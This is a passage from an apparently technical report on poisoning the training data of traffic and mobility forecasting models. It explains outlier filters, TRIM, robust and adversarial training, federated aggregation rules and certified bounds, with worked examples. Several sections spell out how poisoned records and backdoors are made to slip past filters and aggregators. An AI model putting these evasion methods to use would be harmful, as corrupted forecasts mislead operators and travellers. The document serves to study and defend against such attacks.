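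False forecasts can make bus passengers wait longer overall. Suppose two lines each have six evenly spaced buses an hour and 1,000 passengers who arrive at random, so the average wait on both is 5 minutes. Because of an inflated crowding forecast, the operator moves one bus an hour from the second line to the first. The average wait falls to 4.3 minutes on the first line but rises to 6 on the second, and total waiting time increases by about 3%. The second line loses more time than the first gains because each extra bus on a line saves less time than the one before.

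A ride-hailing company may also use the forecast to set fares. If 100 people would travel for £10 but only 80 for £13, an inflated forecast that raises the fare to £13 increases the company's takings from £1,000 to £1,040. Twenty people stay at home or find another way to travel, and the other 80 pay £240 more between them. Drivers gain from this, which gives them a financial motive to inflate the forecast. A deflated forecast keeps fares low at a busy time, and customers then wait longer because fewer drivers turn up.

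### When the consequences become training data

After a false forecast changes where vehicles go, the next set of training data includes genuine records of the result. These records can either correct the original error or preserve it, depending mostly on what the operator counts.

In the taxi example, the company records 60 pickups in the north and 40 in the south. If it trains the next model on these figures, the new forecast is 60 to 40, and the company again sends 60 taxis north. The error then persists without further attacks, even if an engineer deletes every false record, because completed trips measure demand only up to the number of taxis available. If only 40 people an hour wanted a taxi on each side, the same false forecast would leave 20 taxis idle in the north, but the company would record 40 pickups on each side and the next forecast would be right. Poisoned demand forecasts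 are therefore most likely to last where vehicles are scarce.

The company can weaken this loop by recording unsuccessful requests as well as completed trips. In the example, it would then see 60 requests on each side. This works less well if people in the south learn that no taxi comes and stop asking. The problem is harder for bike-sharing, because an empty station records no departures, and a model may underestimate demand there when people wanted bikes but none were available.

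Fares tend to push the error the other way. The company that charged £13 records 80 trips where 100 people would have travelled for £10. A model that ignores the price will learn that demand is low, so its next forecast may be too low instead of too high.

Genuine travel-time records also tend to counteract the original error. If the forecast for route 1 is 4 minutes too low, phones on that route report 22 minutes and those on route 2 report 18. A model trained on these reports will recommend route 2. But if all 1,500 drivers follow the recommendation at once, route 2 will take 30 minutes, and the next day's data will make route 1 look faster again.

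*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes such a swing in a simulation where AI agents acted as drivers and chose a road in each round. A traffic message with a warning had left most of them crowded onto one road. When the researchers replaced it with plain numerical reports, between 96% and 100% of the agents moved to the nearly empty road in the next round, and the average trip still took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips in the last 15 rounds averaged 67 to 74 minutes. When the researchers instead switched from plain reports to the warning, trips averaged 91 to 96 minutes over the same rounds. People responded to the warning differently, so these figures are a poor guide to human drivers and are more relevant to cars that choose their own routes.

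False congestion can persist because drivers who avoid the road stop sending the accurate data that would correct the error. But when an attack hides a real jam, more drivers take that road, and their phones send data that reveals the jam.

### What limits the damage

Many false forecasts change no routes because the alternative is too slow. If route 2 took 30 + x/100 minutes with x drivers on it, all 1,500 drivers would use route 1 and arrive in 25 minutes. An attacker would have to add more than 5 minutes of false delay to the forecast for route 1 before anyone switched. A smaller false delay may still give drivers the wrong arrival time.

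Drivers who ignore the app protect the network only when they greatly outnumber those who follow it. Suppose, in the original two-route example, that some drivers always keep to the route they used before the attack, while the rest follow the app until its two forecasts match. An attacker who adds 4 minutes to the forecast for route 1 gets the full effect with only 300 followers out of 1,500 drivers. Subtracting 4 minutes takes 600 followers, because two-thirds of them were already on route 1 and have no need to move. With 300 followers, subtracting 4 minutes puts 1,100 vehicles on route 1 and raises the total to 30,700 instead of 31,800.

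*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) found that traffic flowed best when 30–60% of drivers followed honest live routing advice. It also modeled congestion as an epidemic spreading between roads, and found that congestion spread least relative to how fast it cleared when 40% of drivers followed the advice. Very high use of navigation apps can therefore make traffic worse even without an attack. It would probably also leave fewer drivers on their usual roads to absorb the effect of a false forecast, though the study did not test this.

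Live data offer stronger protection. Google combines live information from users with historical data, some of it from governments (Wang, 2026, *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*). If the service gave equal weight to an accurate live estimate and a historical one that was 4 minutes too low, the error would shrink to 2 minutes. In the two-route example, halving the error would cut the extra travel time by more than half, from 1,800 vehicle-minutes to 700, because the extra time grows faster than the error.

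Live correction works only if vehicles on the road send genuine data and the software acts on it. A driver who uses a road falsely marked as closed supplies evidence that it is open, but a service may give the closure notice priority over that evidence. The usual correction, which relies on passing drivers to confirm each report, also failed for the stale hazards that McNeal described.

Some decisions are also made too early for live data to correct a false forecast. A bike-share company has to load its trucks the night before, and a bus operator may set its timetable weeks in advance. In contrast, a driver halfway through a trip can take another road when the forecast turns out to be wrong, and a taxi driver can leave a district after finding no customers there.

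## What does outlier filtering catch, and what does it miss?

An outlier filter removes or down-weights records that are far from normal values or from the model's predictions. Trainers often start with one because it needs only the data they already have. It can stop crude attacks, such as a false jam of 8 km/h on a road where traffic normally moves at 50 km/h. It does much less against an attacker who keeps every false record plausible, and it also removes genuine records of crashes, storms and closures.

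### Comparing a reading with its usual value

The simplest filter compares each reading with others from the same road, hour and weekday. Suppose a sensor recorded these speeds at five o'clock on ten Mondays, in km/h:

46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54

The median is 50. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the readings from that value, which here is 2. For data that follow a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so engineers call the product a robust standard deviation. The filter removes a reading x if

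|x − median| > c × 1.4826 × MAD

where c is the cut that the engineer chooses. With c at 3.5, the limit lies 10.4 km/h from the median, and the filter keeps speeds between 39.6 and 60.4 km/h.

If an attacker adds an eleventh reading of 20 km/h, the median and the MAD stay the same and the filter removes the false reading. A filter based on the mean and standard deviation would do worse, because the false reading distorts both. The mean becomes 47.3 and the standard deviation 9.4, so the reading of 20 lies only 2.9 standard deviations away and a cutoff of 3.5 would not remove it. No reading in a set of eleven, however extreme, can lie more than 3.02 standard deviations from the set's mean.

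The MAD rule uses only the value of a reading, so it would also remove a true reading of 20 from a day with a crash. It also misses smaller false readings. If the attacker lowers four of the original ten readings by 8 km/h, turning 48, 49, 50 and 50 into 40, 41, 42 and 42, all four stay above the rule's limit. The mean falls by 3.2, to 46.8 km/h, which adds about 50 seconds to the forecast for a 12-minute trip. Forecasting the median instead would not help here, since the median falls to 46.5 km/h.

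Comparing readings from the same time of day matters because traffic changes so much over a day. Obioma and colleagues use the median and MAD for each time of day in SafeTime, their defence against backdoors, which flags channels with suspicious movements. They do so because the largest movements in the raw data are ordinary events such as the morning rise in traffic. When they scored movements against the whole series instead, SafeTime wrongly flagged 394 unattacked channels across their poisoned test data, rather than 124.

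Comparing only readings from the same weekday and time leaves a small sample, though. Four weeks of training data include only four Mondays at five o'clock. Pooling all the weekdays would give 20 readings, but would mix Mondays with Fridays. On a quiet road, if a sensor counts no vehicles in most intervals at three in the morning, the MAD is zero and the rule removes every interval in which a car passed. An engineer has to set a minimum width for the accepted range to prevent this.

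### Detectors that learn what normal data look like

The MAD rule checks one value at a time. A learned detector can check several values together, so it might flag a speed that is normal on its own but odd for the number of vehicles on the road. Two common learned detectors are the isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM).

An isolation forest cuts the data at random places until each record stands alone. It repeats this many times and averages the number of cuts each record needed, which is low for unusual records. With a false reading of 20 added to the ten Monday readings, the first cut falls somewhere between 20 and 54. It has a 76% chance of landing below 46, which isolates the false reading, and only a 3% chance of isolating the genuine reading of 54.

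A one-class SVM draws a boundary, which can be curved, around the training data and flags any new record outside it. The engineer chooses roughly what share of the training records may fall outside. A larger share gives a tighter boundary, which catches more false records but also rejects more genuine ones.

Wang and colleagues tested both detectors on two attacks against a model that tells cars from trucks. The detectors, trained on clean data, found all four records added by the cruder attack, MaxLoss, but none of the nine added by the researchers' own attack, which uses semi-derivatives.

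MaxLoss adds whichever record best separates the current model from the one the attacker wants, and such records tend to be extreme. The semi-derivative attack instead copies a genuine record near the boundary between cars and trucks and changes the copy until it has the desired effect. It keeps each value within its range in the genuine data, so a simple check for impossible values would find nothing.

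This was a small test, with 13 false records and two measurements per vehicle. Wang and colleagues don't report how many genuine vehicles the detectors would have rejected, so a stricter setting might have caught some of the nine. But the detectors were trained on data known to be clean, which few operators have, so their failure is more informative than their success.

An engineer who has examples of an attack can train a detector to recognise it. Ilbert and colleagues, who studied forecasts of mobile network traffic, trained one neural network to detect perturbed inputs and another to repair them before they reached the forecaster. On perturbed data, the combination's squared error was up to 2.5 times lower than that of the models they compared it with. On clean data, even the best version kept only about 92% of the original forecaster's performance. The detector was tested on the same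 general kind of perturbation it was trained on, and the attack changed the inputs of a finished model rather than its training data. The detector may therefore miss an unfamiliar kind of poison in an archive.

### Filters inside the fit

Some filters work while the model is being fitted and treat a record as suspect if it has a large residual, the gap between the record and the model's prediction. The three best known are Huber loss, RANSAC and TRIM, and the stadium example illustrates how they differ. In that example, the genuine delays at minutes 0 to 4 equal the minutes since the whistle. An attacker who raises the last delay from 4 to 6 minutes pushes the least-squares forecast for minute 5 from 5 minutes to 6.6.

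Huber loss penalises small residuals by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. For a residual r, the penalty is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

where δ is the size at which the rule changes. A record beyond δ still pulls on the line, but no harder as it moves further away. With δ at half a minute, the stadium forecast is 6 minutes, so Huber loss removes less than half of the error. A smaller δ would remove more, and would bring the method closer to fitting a median.

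RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a small random sample and counts how many records agree with it within a chosen tolerance. It repeats this many times and keeps the model that agrees with the most records. Fitting a line takes only two records. Six of the ten possible pairs in the stadium data contain no false record, and each gives the right line, which agrees with four records. With a tolerance of half a minute, no line through the false record agrees with more than three. RANSAC therefore finds the right line after a few tries.

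Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed TRIM specifically to resist poisoning. It needs to know how many records are false, and works as follows:

1. Fit the model to a random subset as large as the number of genuine records.
2. Calculate the residual of every record, including those outside the subset.
3. Keep the same number of records as before, choosing those with the smallest residuals.
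4. Refit the model to them, and repeat until the error stops changing.

TRIM does surprisingly badly on the stadium data. Suppose it is set to leave out one of the five records, since one is false, and it happens to start without the genuine record from minute 3. The false record has high leverage and makes the line so steep that the record from minute 3 has the largest residual. TRIM therefore keeps the false record, permanently leaves out the genuine one, and forecasts a delay of 7.2 minutes, which is worse than the forecast with no defence. Of the five possible starting subsets, only the one without the false record is certain to lead to the right line.

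Real archives are larger, and other genuine records from around minute 4 would normally keep the fitted line in place. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on four kinds of linear regression, using records of medicine doses, loan interest rates and house prices. In most experiments, its squared error was less than 1% above that of a model trained on clean data. They report that it improved on Huber loss by a factor of 1,295 and on RANSAC by a factor of 75.

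The number of inputs helps explain why RANSAC did worse on the medical data than the stadium example would suggest. The medical data had 167 inputs, so a sample needs 168 records to determine an ordinary linear model. If a fifth of the records are false, a random sample of that size will almost certainly include some of them, whereas a random pair will include none 64% of the time. A traffic forecaster that uses an hour of readings from hundreds of sensors has far more inputs than the medical model.

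### What TRIM guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage that false records can do. If an attacker adds p false records to n genuine ones, and α = p/n is less than 1, the best possible solution to TRIM's problem satisfies

average squared error on (1 − α)n of the genuine records ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) × the clean model's training loss

With 100 genuine records and 20 false ones, the model's squared error on at least 80 of the genuine records is at most 1.25 times the clean model's loss. This bound is proven for any false records the attacker chooses.

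The limit covers only 80 of the 100 genuine records, because TRIM keeps 100 records and up to 20 of those may be false. The other 20 genuine records are unprotected, so if crashes, snow and football matches account for 5% of the genuine records, TRIM could discard every record of these events without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the best solution, and TRIM may stop at a worse one, as it did in the stadium example.

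TRIM needs an estimate of how many records are false, which an operator rarely knows. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested estimates from 0% to 10% and found that TRIM's success depended heavily on choosing the right one. Suppose an archive has 1,000 genuine records and 40 false ones. With an estimate of 2%, TRIM keeps about 1,020 records, so at least 20 false ones remain. With an estimate of 10%, it keeps about 945, so it discards at least 55 genuine ones even if it finds every false one. In the paper's tests, errors were higher when the estimate was too low or too high. The tests did not use traffic data, but the same arithmetic would apply.

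Wang and colleagues tested all three methods against their attack on the estimated queue length at a traffic light. None of the methods identified the false records well enough to correct the estimate.

### Why careful poison passes

In a simplified version of the queue attack, five vehicles reach a junction at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds and wait 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 seconds. The line through these delays reaches zero at 40 seconds, which marks the end of the queue. An attacker changes the delays to 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4. The line now reaches zero at 45 seconds, so the estimated queue is 12.5% longer.

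No delay has changed by more than 4 seconds, and all five records still lie exactly on a straight line, so every residual is zero. Huber loss has no large residuals to down-weight, RANSAC counts every record as an inlier, and TRIM has no basis for keeping one record over another. The small changes work because they all turn the line in the same direction.

The attacks in the TRIM experiments were less subtle. Jagielski and colleagues' fastest attack draws its inputs from a distribution resembling the real data, then sets each false outcome to the lowest or highest permitted value. These records have large residuals once TRIM has a roughly correct model, which probably explains why TRIM succeeded in those experiments but failed on the queue. TRIM may be a good defence against false records with large errors, even when there are many of them, but a poor one when the errors are small and consistent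 with each other.

A filter can also fail if its limits are calculated from poisoned data. Suppose an attacker replaces four of the ten Monday readings (48, 49, 50 and 50) with 20, and the operator calculates the MAD from the poisoned list. The median falls only to 46.5, but the MAD rises from 2 to 7. The lower limit drops from 39.6 to about 10 km/h, so the filter keeps all four false readings, which lower the mean by 11.7 km/h. A filter based on an earlier, clean list would have removed all four.

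False records can make each other harder for an isolation forest to detect in the same way. If the detector trains on the list that contains 40, 41, 42 and 42, the first random cut has a 1 in 14 chance of isolating the false 40, the same as for the genuine 54. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training their detectors on clean data, but they warn that detectors built on historical data may learn from poisoned samples.

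Basing a filter on old data offers some protection, since an attack that began last month cannot have affected last year's readings. But traffic changes when a new road opens or a season ends, and a filter based on last year's speeds may then reject accurate readings for weeks.

On a quiet road, false reports can outnumber genuine ones and set the median, so the filter removes the genuine reports instead. The overall share of false data is a poor guide to this risk. In the Ingolstadt simulation, fake vehicles were rare across the city but in the majority on the targeted roads. If an operator set TRIM to discard a share of records equal to the fake vehicles' citywide share, it could remove genuine records of crash days across the city and still leave mostly false data on the targeted roads.

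### Attacks designed around a filter

Wang and colleagues made their attack hard to notice without designing it to beat any particular filter. An attacker who knows the filter can design an attack to get past it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested such attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), using models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and genuine email.

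They used five filters, which scored each record by one of the following:

- its distance from the centre of its class
- its position along the line between the centres of the two classes
- its loss under a model trained on all the data
- its distance from the main directions in which the data vary
- its distance from its nearest neighbours

Each filter learned its idea of normal from the genuine and false records together, then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

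The attacks placed false records close together so that each looked less isolated. They also searched only among records that the filter would accept, which adds a constraint to the attacker's two-level problem. The full search would have taken too much computation, so the researchers devised three approximations.

With false records equal to 3% of the data, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on a set of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade the filters, failed against them. A filter that has stopped every known attack may therefore have succeeded because those attacks were not designed to evade it.

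These figures come from linear text classifiers and don't predict the error of a traffic forecaster. Traffic data may restrict an attacker more, because readings from neighbouring roads and successive times have to be consistent with each other. But any fixed rule has the same basic problem. An attacker who knows that a filter keeps speeds above 39.6 km/h can report 40. Keeping the limit secret makes this harder, though an attacker who is unsure of it can report 42 and lose a little of the effect.

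### Backdoors look normal and are easy to learn

Obioma and colleagues tested a filter on forecasters of traffic, weather and electricity use. For each channel, the filter excluded outlying time steps from the training loss so that the model would not try to predict them. They used the strongest setting that kept the error within 5% of the undefended model's, measured on the last 5% of the training windows. The averages exclude cases where no setting met this limit.

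| Attack | Success rate without the filter | Success rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| TDBA | 0.624 | 0.613 |

The filter made almost no difference. A harsher one might have removed more of the poison, but at a greater cost to ordinary forecasts.

Planted patterns are hard to filter by value because they start from the current level of traffic. On a sensor that counts 200 vehicles in the rush hour, a false rise from 100 to 160 stays within the usual range. During training, Obioma and colleagues excluded values beyond three times each channel's normal range, mainly to catch codes for missing data. This check removed nothing from the three traffic datasets.

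Comparing readings from the same time of day should make a false hump easier to see, but the attack is large enough to distort the comparison. In the usual experiments, about a third of the readings are false. If a third of the readings for one time of day are false and lie far above the genuine ones, which follow a bell curve, the MAD roughly doubles. The upper limit of a 3.5 cutoff then moves to about 8 standard deviations above the median, with both the standard deviation and the median taken from the genuine readings alone.

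Filters that score whole windows have a different weakness, which is that clean readings dilute the poisoned ones. A window of 24 steps from PEMS03 contains 8,592 readings from 358 sensors. One complete BackTime event alters 11 steps at 107 of those sensors, or about 14% of the readings, so the window's score mostly reflects clean data. Obioma and colleagues report that the developers of TimeGuard, the earlier defence, encountered this problem when they adapted thirteen methods from classification to forecasting.

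The TimeGuard tests also show why filters based on training loss fail. The attacker repeats the same pattern hundreds of times, so within a few passes through the data the model predicts the poisoned windows as well as the clean ones. Its prediction error for a real crash stays large because crashes follow no regular pattern. A filter that discards the worst-fitting windows may therefore remove the crash and leave the backdoor.

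Huber loss also did not stop BackTime, since the forecasters that Obioma and colleagues attacked already used a penalty of the same form.

### Losing real events

Severe real disruptions usually deviate more from normal traffic than carefully poisoned data does. Suppose a road has 60 hours of crashes, snow and closures in a year, and an attacker adds 3 hours of false records showing equally slow traffic. A filter that removes every hour this slow deletes 63 hours of data, 95% of which are real.

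Filtering out crash days may barely change the average speed. If a crash slows traffic from 50 to 20 km/h on one day in 50, removing those days raises the average from 49.4 to 50 km/h. The filtering does more harm to a model meant to forecast traffic after a crash. Without examples of traffic staying slow for an hour, the model may predict a quick recovery and send more drivers towards the queue.

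Average error can hide this loss. Suppose the error is 10 km/h during crashes, which make up 2% of the windows, and 5 km/h the rest of the time. The overall MAE is 5.1 km/h. If filtering doubles the error during crashes, the MAE rises only to 5.3, or about 4%. An engineer who accepted any filter that kept the error within 5%, as Obioma and colleagues did in their test, would approve this one. Measuring the error separately on days with known incidents would reveal the problem.

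Removing single readings can also spoil otherwise good windows. If the filter deletes the slow readings from a crash and the operator fills the gap with typical values, the data show normal speeds where there was a queue. Leaving those steps out of the loss, as the mask did, avoids training the model on these false values, though it still learns nothing about the crash.

### Choosing a threshold

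A stricter filter limits poisoning more but also removes more clean readings. The table continues the Monday example. It assumes that the median and MAD come from clean readings, and that the attacker can move 40% of readings from 50 km/h to the lowest speed the filter keeps. The last column also assumes that clean readings follow a bell curve.

| Cut, in robust standard deviations | Lowest speed kept (km/h) | Largest fall in the mean (km/h) | Ordinary readings removed |
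|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.1 | 2.4 | 1 in 22 |
| 2.5 | 42.6 | 3.0 | 1 in 81 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 3.6 | 1 in 370 |
| 3.5 | 39.6 | 4.2 | 1 in 2,150 |
| 5 | 35.2 | 5.9 | 1 in 1.7 million |

Tightening the cut from 3.5 to 2.5 reduces the largest effect an attacker can have by less than a third, but removes about 27 times as many ordinary readings. In a network like PEMS03, with 358 sensors that each report every five minutes, false alarms would rise from about 48 a day to about 1,280. Real traffic has more extreme values than a bell curve, so the true numbers would be higher. Every cut in the table removes the crash reading of 20 km/h.

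The table also shows how a filter limits poisoning. Without one, four false readings of 20 km/h would lower the mean by 12 km/h. With a cutoff of 3.5 and a clean reference, the same attacker can lower it by at most 4.2 km/h. The attacker must therefore accept a smaller bias or falsify more records, though the filter doesn't prevent poisoning altogether.

Filtering is most worthwhile on busy roads with a long and fairly clean history, where losing a few genuine readings does little harm. It also removes bad readings caused by stuck sensors, wrong units and other faults, which may well be more common than attacks. On a rural road where two phones report each hour, a filter has too little data to tell a genuine report from a false one. Filtering is also a poor sole defence against an insider who can edit the archive, because that person can read the medians the filter uses and keep every false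 value within its limit.

Automatically deleting flagged records removes real events along with poison. An engineer can instead set the records aside, check them against other evidence, such as an incident log, and restore the confirmed events. At a cutoff of 3.5, someone might manage to check the 48 readings flagged each day. At 2.5, most of the 1,280 flagged readings would go unchecked, and the operator would again have to choose between losing real events and keeping poison.

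## Can training be made to tolerate poisoned data?

Robust training limits how much any small share of the data can change the model, because some false records will get past every check. Huber loss, RANSAC and TRIM are simple forms of it. Researchers also call a model "robust" if it withstands false live inputs, but a method that protects against poisoned training data may do nothing against false live inputs, and vice versa.

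The two aims can even conflict. Suppose a forecaster predicts the speed on a road as a weighted average of the latest live reading and the usual speed for that hour. The usual speed comes from the archive, and both are normally 50 km/h.

| Weight on the live reading | Forecast if an attacker lowers the live reading to 40 | Forecast if an attacker lowers the archived speed to 40 | Forecast in a real jam of 20 km/h |
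|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41 | 49 | 23 |
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 35 |

Moving from the first row to the second reduces the damage from a false live reading from 9 km/h to 5 km/h. But it makes the damage from a poisoned archive five times as large and causes the model to badly underestimate a real jam.

### Training on disturbed inputs

Adversarial training prepares a model for false live inputs. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the small change to the history that would increase the forecast's error the most. The model then trains on the altered history, with the true outcome as the correct answer. In symbols, the trainer chooses θ to minimise

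(1/n) Σ max ℓ( f_θ(history + δ), what followed ), where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and ε limits the size of the change. The method alters only the history and trusts what followed. In a poisoned archive, what followed may be false too, and adversarial training would then teach the model to give the false answer.

An early test on traffic looked encouraging but covered a narrow range of attacks. In 2022, *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* reported results for Graph WaveNet, a graph-based forecaster, on PEMS-BAY, which holds five months of speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. An attacker who altered the live readings of 10% of the sensors, by up to half the full range of speeds, raised the MAE from 2.0 to about 6.2 mph. After adversarial training that concentrated on the most influential sensors, the same attacks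 raised it only to about 2.5 mph. The four test attacks differed only in how they picked the sensors, and they altered the readings much as the training had.

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (July 2026) tested a different kind of attack. It alters the readings of five connected sensors and their immediate neighbours to imitate a real jam, which builds smoothly and looks consistent from one sensor to the next. The study covered five forecasters on three datasets: PEMS-BAY, METR-LA (speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles) and PeMS-D4 (vehicle counts from 307 sensors). It tested RDAT, a leading form of adversarial training for traffic, which trains models on readings altered by limited amounts, as well as models trained on the imitation jams.

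The table gives the MAE on the five targeted sensors for some of the 15 combinations, in mph for the first three rows and vehicles per five minutes for the last two. The final column is for models trained on imitation jams and then attacked with a jam that reached one ring of sensors further out.

| Forecaster and data | No defence | RDAT | Trained on imitation jams | Same, wider jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
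| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 16.0 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 25.6 |
| STGCN, METR-LA | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 21.1 |

The model trained with RDAT did worse than the undefended one in 5 of the 15 combinations, and the median improvement was only about 6%. The study calls RDAT "nearly useless" against this attack. That is a little harsh, since RDAT cut the error by 63% in the last row and beat training on the attack itself, but an operator could not have known in advance which model it would help.

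In the study, training on false jams helped in all 15 combinations, but the protection weakened when the jam spread further than in training. For STGCN on PEMS-BAY, the error rose from 13.7 to 34.8 mph when the jam reached two rings further out. A convincing false jam looks like a real one, so a model that learns to ignore it will also tend to ignore real congestion. Adding a detector that flags suspect sensors to the forecasting model worked better than this training in 13 of the 15 combinations.

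All these attacks falsified live inputs to models trained on clean data, so the results don't show how well adversarial training resists poisoning. Neither study tested whether adversarial training makes a model less responsive to a backdoor trigger. The 2026 results are still a reason to be wary of any training defence, including one against poisoning, that researchers have tested on only one kind of attack.

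### Sending updates instead of records

In federated learning, the training records stay with the vehicles or operators. This keeps people's trips private, but the server can't filter the records. In each round of training, the server sends out the current model, every participant trains it further, and the server combines the returned models, usually by averaging them.

A malicious participant can falsify its records and then train as instructed, or it can ignore the records and send back false parameters. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes several ways to falsify the parameters. The crudest reverses the direction of an update, so that the shared model gets worse. A subtler attack keeps each false parameter within the normal spread of the honest ones. Another copies one honest participant's update, which gives that participant more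 influence and everyone else less.

The server can limit the damage by replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Suppose seven operators each send a value for the parameter that controls how much the forecast rises on Saturday mornings. Five operators serve ordinary towns and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The sixth serves a ski resort, where Saturday is the busiest morning of the week, and sends 3.0. The seventh is an attacker and sends 10.

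| How the server combines the values | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the six honest values, for comparison | 1.33 |
| Mean of all seven | 2.57 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.44 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two values at each end | 1.10 |
| Median | 1.10 |

As with travel times, the median resists poisoning only while attackers are in the minority. Even then, it can fall anywhere within the range of the honest values, which may be wide. If five fake operators sent 10 alongside the six honest ones, the median would be 3.0, and the model would forecast Saturdays in every town as if it were a ski resort.

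A neural network also has a great many parameters, and the server takes the median of each one separately. If each of a million parameters is off by only 0.01, the whole model is a distance of 10 from where it should be, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) classes the median and the trimmed mean as "weak" rules, meaning that other rules have better worst-case limits on the error. ("Byzantine" participants are ones that may send anything at all.)

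### Honest participants who look like attackers

In the example, dropping two values at each end removes the ski resort's value along with the attacker's. The server receives only the numbers, so it can't distinguish a 3.0 produced by real skiers from one an attacker made up. Taking the median also excludes the resort's value. With either method, the shared model will underestimate the resort's Saturday traffic.

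*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) describes the same difficulty for cars that jointly train a model to classify road surfaces from camera images. An honest car that mostly meets one kind of weather and road sends unusual updates, and an attacker who labels uneven roads as smooth can hide among such cars. *FedTrident* therefore rates each car over many training rounds, excludes those whose rating falls too low, and removes their past contributions from the model. The server can learn more from a long record than from one odd update, but an honest car with unusual routes stays unusual in every round.

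### Tests on mobile networks and vehicles

Zhang and colleagues tested these rules on forecasts of mobile internet use in Milan, using data from 100 base stations and adding fake ones. The model predicted each station's load one time step ahead. Each fake station sent back

η × (base model) + (1 − η) × (current model)

where the base model is a fixed model that the attacker wants the shared one to resemble, and η starts at 10. The false model therefore lies in the direction of the base model but ten times as far away. The attacker needs no data from real stations and does not have to know how the server combines the updates.

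With 20% fake stations, the median kept the MAE at or below 0.217 against five older attacks, compared with 0.211 when there was no attack. Against the new attack, the error reached at least 100, where the researchers capped their figures. The share of fake stations made a large difference:

| Share of fake stations | MAE under the new attack, using the median |
|---|---|
| None | 0.211 |
| 5% | 0.229 |
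| 10% | 0.258 |
| 20% or more | at least 100 |

The collapse at 20% is surprising, because a median with 20% false values must still lie between honest ones. The damage probably builds up because each round pulls the model slightly off course, and the honest stations then start the next round from the wrong place. A guarantee for one round therefore may not protect the model over a full training run.

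The trimmed mean also failed against this attack, as did five more elaborate rules. Zhang and colleagues' own defence, GLID, estimates a normal range for each parameter, discards values outside it and gives more weight to those near the mean. It worked well against the older attacks but left an error of 72.4 against the new one, more than 340 times the normal level. A forecast that wrong would be useless, although the researchers describe the result as stable.

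This was model poisoning. A participant who only falsified records would probably do less harm per round, since its update would still come from ordinary training. The results therefore indicate how federated systems fail, but provide little evidence about a company that trains on one central archive. The same limitation applies to the vehicle-path tests by Garg and colleagues, in which common defences also failed to stop a targeted attack.

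*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, October 2026) did falsify training records, but for a model that classifies messages rather than one that forecasts traffic. Vehicles broadcast safety messages to report their position, speed and acceleration, and the shared model was trained to tell honest messages from malicious ones. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the training data but leaves the labels unchanged. Here the attacker took 10% of the honest messages on each compromised vehicle and gave them extreme values typical of malicious ones. The model learned to accept such values, so malicious messages that used them got through. The attack succeeded more often as more vehicles were compromised, while accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed.

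The researchers' defence looks for messages labelled honest that resemble malicious ones or closely duplicate each other, then relabels or removes the most suspicious. It kept the attack's success rate low without reducing ordinary accuracy. Each vehicle has to run the defence on its own data before training. This would work against someone who feeds false messages to an honest vehicle, but an attacker who controls the vehicle's software could presumably switch the defence off.

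The attack has no exact counterpart in traffic forecasting, because altering a series changes the values the model is trained to predict as well as its inputs. Relabelling doesn't apply either, because forecasting doesn't have two classes to switch between.

### What a guarantee would cover

The evidence for the defences so far comes from tests against known attacks. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can move a prediction past a stated value. For example, a certificate might guarantee that a forecast of 13 minutes would have stayed below 15 no matter which three training records an attacker added or deleted. TRIM's guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average error over most of the genuine records, so a single forecast could still be badly wrong.

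Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, obtain such certificates by a kind of vote. They split the training data into T separate parts, train one model on each, and use the median of the T predictions. Each record belongs to only one part, so a false record can corrupt only one model. If T is odd and m of the models predict no more than some limit, the median is certain to stay within that limit after

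R = m − (T + 1)/2

records have been added or deleted, even if each one makes its model's prediction absurd.

Suppose nine models predict that a trip will take 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15 and 18 minutes. The median is 13. Eight models predict 15 minutes or less, and five are enough to keep the median at or below 15, so R = 8 − 5 = 3. An attacker who corrupts three of those eight models can't push the median above 15 minutes, but one who corrupts four could.

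Windows of traffic data overlap, so if the trainer assigned them to models at random, a single false reading could reach all nine models. To prevent this, the trainer could give each model its own block of consecutive weeks and drop the windows that cross a boundary. The certificate would then hold however many records an attacker falsified, as long as they all fell within three blocks. It would not cover an attacker who falsified a few records every week, as the published backdoors do. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) also uses each record's arrival time, and its guarantees can hold for an unlimited number of false records.

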